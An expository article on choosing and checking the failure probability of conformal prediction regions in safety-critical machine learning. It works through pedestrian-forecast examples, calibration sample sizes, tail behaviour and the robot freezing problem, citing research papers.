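# Choosing and Checking the Failure Probability of Prediction Regions in Safety-Critical Machine Learning

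## What does the failure probability of a prediction region promise?

A prediction region is a set of possible outcomes, built to contain the true outcome with a stated probability. It can be an interval of temperatures, a list of diagnoses, or a patch of road where a pedestrian may be standing two seconds from now. The failure probability, δ, is the highest chance the designer accepts of the true outcome falling outside the region. With δ = 0.05, the region should contain the true outcome at least 95% of the time. Machine learning models often return only a single best guess, so engineers use prediction regions to add a margin of error. Choosing a smaller δ makes the region larger. The mathematics does not determine which δ to use. Authors in the field tend to call it "user-specified" and offer 10% as an example, without discussing the choice further.

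A self-driving car approaching a crossing has to steer around the place where a pedestrian is going to be. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) built a planner for this situation in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* and tested it at a busy intersection in a driving simulator. A neural network forecasts each pedestrian's path, and the planner keeps the car clear of a circle around each forecast position. The forecast position is a single point that doesn't indicate whether the error is likely to be twenty centimetres or two metres, so the planner needs another way to set the circle's radius.

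### From past errors to a radius

Conformal prediction takes the radius from the forecaster's own record of errors. Its most widely used form, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Train the forecaster on one part of the data, and change nothing in it afterwards.
2. Hold out n further cases that played no part in the training. This is the calibration set; for the car, it consists of n recorded walks.
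3. Compute a score for each held-out case, a number that grows as the prediction fits the outcome less well. Here the score is the distance in metres between the forecast position and the actual one.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one ranked p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the region constant, C. If p is larger than n, set C to infinity.
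5. For a new case, put into the region every outcome that would score at most C. With distance as the score, this gives a disc of radius C around the forecast.

Suppose 19 calibration walks give these errors in metres: 0.11, 0.14, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.33, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.51, 0.58, 0.64, 0.70, 0.79, 0.88, 1.02, 1.21 and 1.64. For δ = 0.05 the rank is p = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so C is the largest error, and every new forecast gets a circle of radius 1.64 m. For δ = 0.10 the rank drops to 18 and the radius to 1.21 m.

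Distance is only one possible score. Dividing it by an estimate of how erratic each walker is gives larger circles for more erratic walkers. For a classifier, the score can be the negative of the probability that the model assigns to a label, and the region is then the set of all labels with a high enough probability. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls the score the most important decision in practice, because a bad one produces regions too large to be useful. The coverage, meaning the probability that the region contains the true outcome, is at least 1 − δ whichever score the designer picks.

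### Why the rank is enough

That last claim requires no assumptions about how pedestrians move or how good the network is, only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. This means that shuffling them into any other order would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent.

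The proof takes a few lines. Since the forecaster no longer changes, exchangeable cases have exchangeable scores. Call the calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ and the new one Sₙ₊₁, suppose that no two are equal, and line up all n + 1 in order of size. Nothing distinguishes the new score from the others, so it is equally likely to stand in any of the n + 1 places. The new outcome is inside the region exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ C. As C is the p-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when fewer than p calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, which is to say when the new score stands in one of the first p places. Therefore

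P(the region contains the new outcome) = p/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ties between scores can only raise this probability. Without ties, rounding raises it at most 1/(n + 1) above the target. In the example, the circle misses the new pedestrian only if the new error is the largest of twenty, which has a chance of exactly one in twenty.

The argument holds however large the errors are, so a very poor forecaster still gets 95% coverage, but with very large circles. It relies entirely on exchangeability, which is easy to lose. A network fits the walks it trained on better than new ones, so scores from training data would be too small, which is why some cases are held out. Nineteen video frames of one person are not nineteen exchangeable cases if the next frame shows somebody else. Lindemann and colleagues also have to assume that the car's driving does not alter how pedestrians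 walk, which they say holds approximately when the car drives conservatively.

The idea goes back to Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's *Learning by Transduction* (1998, reposted in 2013), which attached a confidence to each prediction of a support-vector machine, a type of classifier. The paper explained that a prediction made with 95% confidence is as unlikely to fail as a £1 ticket is to win £20 in a fair lottery. Vovk, Gammerman and their students developed this into conformal prediction over the next few years, and the split version appeared in 2002.

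### What the 95% refers to

The probability in the proof is taken over all n + 1 draws, the calibration walks as well as the new one. If a thousand teams with the same forecaster each recorded their own 19 walks, computed their own radius, and then met one new pedestrian, about fifty of them would see a miss, an outcome outside the region. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee because it averages jointly over calibration sets and new cases.

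A single team has only one radius, here 1.64 m, and a fixed share of future pedestrians will end up outside it. That share may be 2% or 9%, because the guarantee limits only the average across teams. With 19 walks, independent draws and no ties, about 38% of teams end up with a circle that covers less than 95% of future pedestrians. The guarantee also averages over new cases, so a region can meet its overall level while missing far more often for running children than for adults.

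The guarantee also requires choosing δ before anyone looks at the calibration scores, because the proof treats p as a constant. If a designer sees the errors, finds 1.64 m inconvenient and switches to δ = 0.10, then p depends on the data and the argument from equally likely places no longer applies.

A miss does not necessarily cause an accident. Lindemann and colleagues use, as one illustration, a safety rule that requires half a metre between car and pedestrian. Their planner enforces such a rule by adding the circle's radius C to the required distance, so with C = 1.64 m the car stays at least 2.14 m from the forecast position. As long as the pedestrian is inside the circle, the real gap cannot fall below half a metre. A pedestrian who leaves the circle may well do so on the side away from the car, which does not break the rule. So for this one forecast, the chance of breaking the half-metre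 rule is at most δ, and may be far lower, provided that the planner finds a path and the car follows it. Accidents can also happen without a miss, for instance when the brakes fail or the camera never detected the pedestrian.

A prediction region also differs from a confidence interval, though both usually come with "95%" attached. A confidence interval estimates a fixed unknown quantity, such as the forecaster's average error. The 19 errors above have a mean of 0.57 m, and the textbook 95% confidence interval for the true mean runs from about 0.38 to 0.76 m. Only 7 of the 19 individual errors lie in that range. More data would shrink the interval towards a single point, because with enough data the mean can be estimated as precisely as one likes. The radius C would instead settle near the error that 95% of forecasts stay below, and only a better forecaster could reduce it further. A safety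 margin based on the confidence interval would therefore account only for uncertainty about the average error, when the car needs a margin that covers the error in its forecast for the next pedestrian.

### Other methods with such a number

Several techniques, including conformal prediction, require the user to choose a failure probability, but its exact meaning varies among them.

The oldest approach is to assume a model of the errors. For example, a forecasting network can output the mean and spread σ of a Gaussian distribution. If the errors are Gaussian with the same spread in both directions on the road, a circle of radius σ√(2 ln(1/δ)), about 2.45σ for δ = 0.05, misses 5% of the time. This guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the real spread is 1.5 times the network's σ, the same circle misses 26% of the time. Such an underestimate is a realistic worry because, as *PAC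 Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) points out, deep networks typically overfit their training data and become overconfident. The model-based and conformal approaches give similar results when the model is right. In an exercise by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates on Gaussian data with a known common correlation, the two intervals nearly coincide when there are many observations. If the model is wrong but the data are exchangeable, only the conformal interval keeps its coverage. The two approaches also combine well, with the network's σ used in the score to shape the region and calibration used to set the level.

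Calibration-conditional methods address the problem of the single team. They use a second number, β, and guarantee that the region from the one calibration set in hand has coverage of at least 1 − δ, except with probability β over the draw of that set. Computer scientists call such guarantees PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction already provides them if the user runs it at a level somewhat stricter than δ. The method of Park and colleagues is nearly equivalent. It allows k misses on the calibration set, where k is the largest number for which a region with a true miss rate of δ would have k or fewer misses with probability below β. According to *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, results about a general rule for future cases usually need two such numbers, while a prediction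 about one particular case needs only one. The stronger guarantee requires independent draws from one distribution, as exchangeability alone no longer suffices. Statisticians had the idea by the 1940s. As Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues note in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), the "tolerance regions" of that time contained, say, 90% of a population with probability 99%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) extended the two-number form to coverage for particular inputs. The notation in the original papers differs from ours, as Vovk (2012) and Park and colleagues both write ε for δ and δ for β. Park and colleagues also call their regions "confidence sets", although these contain outcomes and not parameters.

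Scenario optimization comes from control engineering, where the engineer wants a decision rather than a region. The engineer collects m samples of whatever is uncertain, such as demand on a power grid, and picks the best decision that satisfies a constraint for every sample, perhaps after discarding r of them as outliers. The violation probability is the chance that a fresh sample breaks the constraint. In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) show that for a standard class of convex problems with d decision variables, the violation probability is at most (r + d)/(m + 1) on average over the samples. They also show that split conformal prediction is a small problem of this kind, in which the decision is one number, the smallest radius that is no less than any of the calibration errors. With 19 walks and nothing discarded, the bound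 is 1/20, which matches the 5% circle from before. If the engineer discards the largest error, the bound becomes 2/20, which matches the 10% circle. A sequel, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), interprets the discarded samples as admissible exceptions in conformal prediction.

Risk control replaces the miss with a loss that can take intermediate values. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) guarantees that the expected loss on a new case stays below a chosen level. The method picks the smallest region setting at which the average loss over the n calibration cases and one imaginary case with the worst possible loss meets that level. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is split conformal prediction. The loss must have an upper limit and must never rise as the region grows. The paper shows that without the second condition,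 the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) loosens this condition by deriving the guarantee from the stability of the calibration algorithm, which holds automatically for well-behaved losses.

The level in risk control limits the expected loss, but it is easy to misread as a miss rate. In one experiment in *Conformal Risk Control*, a model outlines gut polyps in medical images, and the loss is the share of a polyp's pixels that the outline leaves out. With 1,000 calibration images and a level of 10%, the average share left out was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. A system that cuts a tenth off every polyp would meet this level. So would one that outlines nine polyps perfectly and misses the tenth, though a doctor would regard the two systems as very different. Bates and colleagues let the user assign a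 loss to each error. In their example, leaving a stroke out of the list of diagnoses for a brain scan has a loss of 100, and leaving out "normal" has a loss of 0.1. Their guarantee has the two-number form, with a limit on the expected loss that holds except with probability β. On this scale, a limit of 1 would allow one overlooked stroke in every hundred patients.

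## How does the chosen level set the size of the region?

With plenty of calibration data, the region constant C is close to the (1 − δ)-quantile of the scores, the value that only a fraction δ of cases exceed. How much a smaller δ enlarges the region therefore depends on the largest scores, the upper tail of the distribution. A much smaller δ adds little to the region if the worst errors are only slightly larger than the usual ones, but it adds a lot if a few errors are enormous.

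### The price of a smaller δ

For a known score distribution, C follows from setting the chance of a score above C equal to δ and solving for C.

If the pedestrian forecast's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in both directions on the road, the chance that the pedestrian ends up further than C from the forecast position is exp(−C²/2σ²). Setting this equal to δ gives the radius quoted earlier, C = σ√(2 ln(1/δ)). The radius grows slowly as δ shrinks because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a billion makes misses fifty million times rarer but increases the radius only from 2.45σ to 6.44σ.

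Exponential tails are heavier. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean b, the chance of a score above C is exp(−C/b), so a region with failure probability δ has radius C = b ln(1/δ). Every tenfold cut in δ adds about 2.3b to the radius, and the region for a one-in-a-billion failure probability is about seven times as wide as the region for 5%.

With a power-law tail, the chance of a score above C is (C/m)^(−1/ξ), where m is the smallest possible score and ξ > 0 measures how heavy the tail is. Setting this chance equal to δ gives C = m·δ^(−ξ), so a tenfold cut in δ multiplies the radius C by 10^ξ. If ξ = 1/4, each tenfold cut multiplies the radius by about 1.8, and the one-in-a-billion region is about 84 times as wide as the 5% region.

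These formulas apply more widely than they may seem to. As Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, explain, under very mild conditions the scores above a high threshold u roughly follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. If a share δ₀ of scores exceeds u, then for smaller δ

C ≈ u + (s/ξ)·[(δ₀/δ)^ξ − 1],

where s sets the scale. A positive ξ means power-law growth, and as ξ approaches zero the growth becomes logarithmic. If ξ is negative, the scores have a maximum and C levels off below it. Position errors must have a maximum, because a pedestrian can only run so far in two seconds, but it may lie far beyond any error on record.

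*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports region sizes for real traffic, using nuPlan, a data set with more than 1,300 hours of driving. The regions have to contain a road user's path over the next several seconds. At intersections, their average area was 303 m² for δ = 0.2, 691 m² for δ = 0.1 and 1,312 m² for δ = 0.05. This is a 4.3-fold increase, whereas the area of a circle would grow 1.9-fold with Gaussian errors and 3.5-fold with exponential ones. In normal driving, the area grew 18-fold, from 29 to 529 m². Part of that increase is excess caution, since the regions for δ = 0.05 missed in only 1% of cases, when 5% was allowed. The rest is probably because normal driving is predictable most of the time, so a small region is enough for 80% of cases, but covering more requires a region large enough for rare, unexpected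 movements.

### What an assumption about the errors saves

An engineer without enough data to calibrate that far into the tail can compute a margin from the mean and standard deviation of the errors. For any distribution with a finite variance, Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of an error k or more standard deviations above the mean to 1/(1 + k²). Setting this limit equal to δ gives k = √((1 − δ)/δ). *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021) derives this value and compares it with the Gaussian one. Nobody can improve on the bound without knowing more about the distribution, because one distribution reaches it exactly. Its error is k standard deviations above the mean with probability δ and slightly below the mean otherwise.

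Further assumptions about the error distribution allow smaller multipliers. Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues (2015), in *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints*, derive them for distributions with a single peak, and for those that are also symmetric. The table compares these with Cantelli's multiplier and with the multipliers for three fully specified distributions. Each entry is the number of standard deviations by which the margin must exceed the mean error.

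| δ | Gaussian | Exponential | Power law, ξ = 1/4 | Symmetric, single peak | Single peak | Mean and standard deviation only (Cantelli) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 2.11 | 2.81 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 3.61 | 3.88 | 4.71 | 6.59 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 5.91 | 9.10 | 14.9 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 12.8 | 64.3 | 471 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 19.7 | 374 | 14,900 | 21,100 | 31,600 |

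Assuming that the error distribution has a single peak cuts Cantelli's margin by about a third, and also assuming symmetry cuts it by about half in total. Both margins still grow like 1/√δ, so at δ = 10⁻⁶ they are hundreds of standard deviations. Slower growth requires an assumption about the tail itself, which is the hardest kind to check. The Gaussian and power-law multipliers are nearly equal at δ = 0.05 but differ by a factor of 62 at 10⁻⁹, so errors that look Gaussian at the 5% level are almost no evidence for a Gaussian margin at 10⁻⁹. The 19 pedestrian errors of the previous section have a mean of 0.57 m and a standard deviation of 0.40 m. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the Gaussian multiplier gives a radius of 2.5 m and Cantelli's gives 400 m.

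Roald and colleagues tested the margins on a standard model of a power grid, with real forecast errors from Austria. They allowed each limit on a line or generator a 10% chance of violation. With the Gaussian margin, no limit was violated more than 11% of the time, even though a statistical test showed that the errors were mostly not Gaussian. Cantelli's margin cut the average violation rate for the limits that mattered to 0.25%, forty times stricter than intended, and produced the most expensive plan. A margin based on Student's t, a heavy-tailed distribution, did worst, with some violation rates above 15%. A heavy-tailed distribution has more cases close to its centre than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, so its margin is smaller at the 10% level and becomes larger only at stricter levels.

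At the levels people usually choose, Cantelli's margin is two to five times the Gaussian one, according to *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Flexibility Planning for Integrated Energy System* (2021). At a failure probability of one in a million, it is 210 times the Gaussian one. An engineer might still prefer Cantelli's margin when the error distribution has no regular shape. Roald and colleagues give the example of intraday electricity trades, which can follow almost any distribution.

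### Steps, better forecasts and other shapes

Split conformal prediction needs no assumption about the tail, because it takes C directly from the n calibration scores. If δ is below 1/(n + 1), the region becomes infinite. Since there are only n scores, C moves in steps. With 19 walks, the available miss rates are 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. A designer who asks for 7% gets the score ranked ⌈20 × 0.93⌉ = 19, which gives the same 1.64 m radius as 5%. The radius drops to 1.21 m only when δ reaches 10%. With 999 walks, the steps would be a tenth of a percentage point. Because only certain miss rates are available, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), an evaluation of models for cancer analysis, reports the exact achievable coverage alongside the nominal target. The steps in C are also uneven, since neighbouring errors in the middle of the list of 19 are about 5 cm apart, while the top two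 are 43 cm apart.

A forecaster with smaller errors gives a smaller region at the same δ. If every error halves, C halves. With exponential tails, moving from δ = 0.05 to 0.01 makes the region 1.54 times as wide, and making the errors 35% smaller would cancel that out. However, C depends on the largest errors, not the average error. At small δ, a network that is usually accurate but occasionally far off may need a larger region than one that is usually less accurate but has no such large errors.

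Better forecasts also take more computing time. Yang, Lee and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, simulated a robot among 40 moving obstacles and compared two neural networks at δ = 0.05. The larger network gave smaller circles. With 60 milliseconds per planning cycle, the robot reached its goal in about 170 steps using the larger network and 195 using the smaller one, and did so without a collision in 97% and 96% of runs, respectively. With only 30 milliseconds, the larger network could not process enough of the obstacles, and the planner ignored the rest. The larger network's success rate fell to 71%, while the smaller network's was 94%.

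The score determines the region's shape. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) explains that plain distance gives a ball, while the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the error in each direction relative to its spread in that direction, gives an ellipsoid. Suppose the errors in predicting a walker's position are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.8 m along the path and 0.2 m across it. A circle that contains 95% of outcomes has a radius of 1.58 m and an area of 7.8 m². An ellipse with the same coverage extends 1.96 m along the path and 0.49 m across it, and has an area of 3.0 m². The ellipse gives a car passing alongside the walker over a metre more room at the same δ.

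### Lists of labels

For a classifier, the size of the region is the number of labels on its list. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a score that adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. For a new case, the list adds labels in the same order until their sum reaches C. Suppose a model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 70%, 15%, 6% and 3%, and twelve others 0.5% each. If C is 0.90, the list has three entries. If a stricter δ raises C to 0.98, it has twelve. The many unlikely diagnoses make the list grow quickly as δ gets smaller, just as a heavy tail does with a radius.

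Gauthier, a researcher at the French institute Inria, illustrates the effect in the magazine *ERCIM News* with a doctor who uses a diagnostic model on a difficult case. At δ = 1% the model returns 15 possible diseases, and at δ = 2% only about five. These numbers do not come from an experiment. A doctor has limited time and money for tests, so a list of 15 is hard to act on. If the doctor picks three of the 15 to test for, the 99% guarantee does not apply to those three, only to the full list.

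With only two labels, a list that contains both is always correct but doesn't help choose between them. In an experiment with δ = 0.02, *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) reported 33 such lists in 200 runs, along with 166 single labels and one empty list. Misses can occur only in the other 167 runs, so an overall miss rate of 2% would mean a miss rate of 2.4% in those runs.

As with distances, a better model makes the region smaller. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that stronger models reached the same coverage with shorter lists. But *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that standard conformal methods do not give the designer an expected average length. A designer who picks δ = 0.01 for safety therefore finds out only afterwards whether the lists are short enough to use.

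### When the region leaves no room

Suppose two pedestrians are forecast to be standing 4 m apart when a delivery robot arrives, and its route runs midway between them. The robot has a radius of 0.35 m and each pedestrian has a radius of 0.25 m, so the robot's centre must stay at least 0.6 m + C from each forecast position. The midpoint is 2 m from each position, so the robot can pass if C is at most 1.4 m. With the 19 walks from before, δ = 0.10 gives C = 1.21 m and the robot goes through. For the same pedestrians and forecast, δ = 0.05 gives C = 1.64 m and the planner finds no way between them.

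The robot now has to wait or go round. Suppose the detour takes it past six other people. At δ = 0.05, the expected number of misses is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, compared with 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 for going between the two pedestrians at δ = 0.10. The stricter level lowers the chance of a miss in each forecast but may make the whole trip less safe. Waiting also has risks, such as when the robot blocks a doorway or a car stops in the middle of a junction.

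Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. *L2B* (2020) describes how, above a certain level of crowding, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes this partly to overly cautious forecasts for the individual pedestrians, which together block every path. Yang and colleagues prove that larger circles can never shorten the fastest route to the goal, because any path that avoids the larger circles also avoids the smaller ones. In their simulations, the larger circles sometimes left the planner with no solution.

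Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) measured this trade-off in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*. They calibrated how far a simulated vehicle strays from its planned path, then shrank the free space and the goal area by that distance. As they raised the target coverage from 30% to 90%, the share of a simulated quadrotor's plans that succeeded rose from about 80% to 100%. Plans made without accounting for the model's errors succeeded about 55% of the time. But the planner also found plans for fewer problems as the target rose, and the success rates exclude problems for which it found none.

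In crowds, treating conformal regions as hard limits can prevent a robot from ever finishing in time. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot crossing a 10 m by 10 m area while eight people walked towards it. A planner that used hard limits had few collisions, but it took 102 seconds on average, against 39 for CoCoNav's own planner, and ran out of time so often that its success rate was 0%. CoCoNav's planner treats the regions as a penalty while it searches for a path, then checks the path against the full regions before the robot moves. If the path fails, the planner checks cautious manoeuvres, such as slowing down or holding position, and if none of them passes, the robot brakes.

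Guo and colleagues also bound the long-run share of time steps in which the robot comes too close to someone. The bound is δ plus the share of steps in which the system has lost track of a pedestrian or no manoeuvre passes the check, not even braking. A smaller δ makes the regions larger, so more checks fail and the bound can rise.

Smaller regions alone would not stop robots from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* cites earlier work arguing that a robot can freeze even with perfect forecasts of every pedestrian, if its planner has no model of how people and robots cooperate. In a dense crowd, people step aside for one another, and a forecast that ignores the robot leaves out the gap they would open for it. Yang and colleagues, like Lindemann and colleagues, assume that the robot does not influence the people around it. A planner that relies on people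 making way could get through with regions of the same size, but it would have to give up that assumption, on which their coverage guarantees depend.

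## How small a failure probability can the calibration data support?

With 19 calibration walks, 5% is the smallest δ for which split conformal prediction gives a finite circle. A designer who wants 1% has to record more walks, and the number needed grows in proportion to 1/δ. The guarantee then holds on average over calibration sets. To be 95% confident that it holds for the particular set collected, the designer needs about three times as many walks. With too few walks for the chosen δ, the designer has to make an assumption about errors larger than any recorded.

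### The smallest δ with a finite region

The region constant C is finite only if its rank, ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, is at most n. This happens exactly when (n + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, or equivalently δ ≥ 1/(n + 1).

A designer therefore needs 19 cases for δ = 0.05, 99 for 0.01, 999 for 0.001 and 999,999,999 for 10⁻⁹. A team that recorded one walk a minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years to reach the last number.

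Some designs need more calibration cases. If the lower and upper ends of a temperature interval are calibrated separately, this limit applies to each end's share of δ, as *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* (2026) sets out. Splitting a δ of 5% equally leaves 2.5% for each end, which requires at least 39 cases. Planners who divide δover many time steps also need more cases, and splitting 5% equally over 20 steps requires at least 399. Engineers who want a separate guarantee for each part of an aircraft need enough cases for every part. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that such data are costly and that some parts have very few cases.

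No method can avoid this limit without further assumptions. Suppose a camera fault puts the forecast 100 m off in one walk in 10,000. About 90% of calibration sets with 1,000 walks contain no such fault, and these sets look the same as those from a camera that never fails. A method that relies only on the data must then give both cameras the same circle. If its radius is a few metres, the faulty camera's miss rate is at least one in 10,000, ten times the 10⁻⁵ that the designer asked for. A radius of 100 m would cover this fault, but another fault might put the forecast a kilometre off.

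### Coverage from a single calibration set

When there are just enough cases to make a region finite, its true miss rate is very uncertain. With 19 walks and δ = 0.05, C is the largest of the 19 errors. The true miss rate exceeds 10% exactly when all 19 errors are below the level that 10% of future forecast errors exceed. Each error is below that level with probability 0.9, so if the walks are independent, the chance that all 19 are is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The same calculation gives a 38% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5%, as mentioned earlier, and a 1.4% chance that it exceeds 20%.

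When C is not the largest score, the calculation needs the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. Replace each calibration score by the share of future scores that lie below it. For independent cases without ties, these shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage is the p-th smallest of them, and it is a standard result that this follows

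Beta(n + 1 − l, l), with l = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The number of calibration scores left outside the region is l − 1. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives this law from ranks alone and uses it to correct the level for small calibration sets. If there are ties, coverage tends to be higher, as Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, proves.

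The mean of this distribution is (n + 1 − l)/(n + 1), which is the marginal guarantee. Its standard deviation is roughly √(δ(1 − δ)/n). For δ = 0.05, this is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and 0.7 with 999.

More data makes the shortfalls smaller but not rarer. About 38% of calibration sets with 19 cases give coverage below 95%. With 999 cases, about 48% do, but usually by less than one percentage point. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method that reweights the calibration cases to match changed conditions. With 2,000 to 20,000 cases, 52–60% of calibration sets fell short of 95%. Adding a margin for sampling error moved the whole distribution of coverage above 95%.

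A designer who lowers δ but collects only the minimum number of calibration cases, n = 1/δ − 1, does not become more certain of the true miss rate relative to δ. The chance that the true miss rate is more than twice δ is (1 − 2δ)ⁿ, which stays near 13.5% however small δ is. Even with δ = 10⁻⁹ and a billion cases, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds δ.

### How many cases a guarantee for one set takes

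A calibration-conditional guarantee limits the chance of such a shortfall to β. If C is the largest score, coverage falls below 1 − δ only when all n scores lie below the (1 − δ)-quantile, which has probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. Setting this to at most β gives

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − δ), which is approximately ln(1/β)/δ for small δ.

The table compares these numbers with the minimum for a finite region.

| δ | Finite region | Guarantee for one set, β = 0.05 | Guarantee for one set, β = 10⁻⁹ |
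|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 405 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 2,062 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 | 20,713 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | 3.0 million | 20.7 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 999,999,999 | 3.0 billion | 20.7 billion |

As a rule of thumb, n calibration cases support a δ as small as about 1/n on average over calibration sets, or about 3/n with β = 0.05. For the 19 walks, the exact calculation at β = 0.05 gives 14.6%, which is the lowest miss rate the team can guarantee for its 1.64 m circle.

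Lowering β takes relatively little extra data because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. Reducing the chance of a bad calibration set from one in twenty to one in a billion takes about seven times as much data, whereas reducing δ by the same factor takes fifty million times as much.

Using the largest score makes the region bigger than it has to be. With 59 cases, the average miss rate is 1/60, or 1.7%, although the designer would have accepted 5%. With more data, the designer can leave some of the largest scores outside the region. The binomial rule described earlier, which Vovk derives and Park and colleagues also use, gives the exact number. For δ = β = 0.05, it allows one score outside with 93 cases, two with 124, and 38 with 1,000. With 1,000 cases, the average miss rate is 3.9%, so the region is much less oversized.

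Hulsman shows that a region with a two-number guarantee has an overall miss rate of at most δ + β − δβ. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, this bound is about 5%, far above δ, because the guarantee alone allows the region to miss every time for 5% of calibration sets. Split conformal prediction does far better than this worst case because the Beta law also limits the miss rates for those sets. If C is the largest of three million scores, the overall miss rate is about one in three million. For a method without such a law, β would have to be about as small as δ to guarantee an overall miss rate close to δ.

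### Thirty unsafe cases or fifty-nine

Robotics researchers disagree about whether a designer needs the guarantee to hold for one particular calibration set, because dangerous situations are rare and expensive to record. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents systems that warn a driver or robot operator of danger. In the driving version, a neural network forecasts how close another car will come. The method collects past situations that turned out to be unsafe and ranks them by forecast distance. The system gives no warning only when the new forecast distance is larger than nearly all of these. A miss is an unsafe situation without a warning, and by the usual rank argument, the average miss rate is at most δ.

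Only unsafe cases count towards n. Luo and colleagues' method needs slightly more than 1/δ of them, and they recommend about 1.5/δ, which is 30 for δ = 0.05. With too few, the system has to warn almost constantly, which is equivalent to an infinite region. Luo and colleagues prove that if a system uses only the ranks and guarantees a miss rate of δ for any distribution, it gives false alarms in at least 1 − (n + 1)δ of safe situations. With 9 unsafe cases and δ = 0.05, that is at least half.

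On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, the method had 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the bound, with false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. For a robot that grasps objects, δ = 0.05 gave a miss rate of 5% and false alarms in 11% of successful grasps. When random noise replaced the grasping score, the miss rate still met the bound, but the false alarm rate rose to 90% to 95%.

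In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), Farid, Snyder and colleagues objected that a designer usually has only one data set. They applied the conformal method to a simple artificial problem with a target miss rate of 5%, and repeated the calibration with fresh data. The average miss rate met the target, but the rate varied so much between calibrations that many individual predictors exceeded it.

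Both groups are right, because Luo and colleagues guarantee the average miss rate over calibration sets, while Farid and colleagues ask about the miss rate for a single set. By the recommended formula, a designer with δ = 0.05 collects 1.5/0.05 − 1 = 29 unsafe cases. The system then gives no warning only if the new forecast distance is larger than all 29, so the average miss rate is 1/30, which is below 5%. But the chance that a system calibrated on one such set has a true miss rate above 5% is 0.95²⁹, or 23%. Cutting that chance to 5% takes 59 unsafe cases, 30 more than the formula recommends.

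Luo and colleagues' results also show the spread that Farid and colleagues describe. On a second driving data set, with about 50 unsafe cases and a target of 6%, they report a variance of 0.0014 in the miss rate across splits and call it very low. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. Part of this variation arises because each test set has few unsafe cases, so the true miss rates vary somewhat less than the measured ones.

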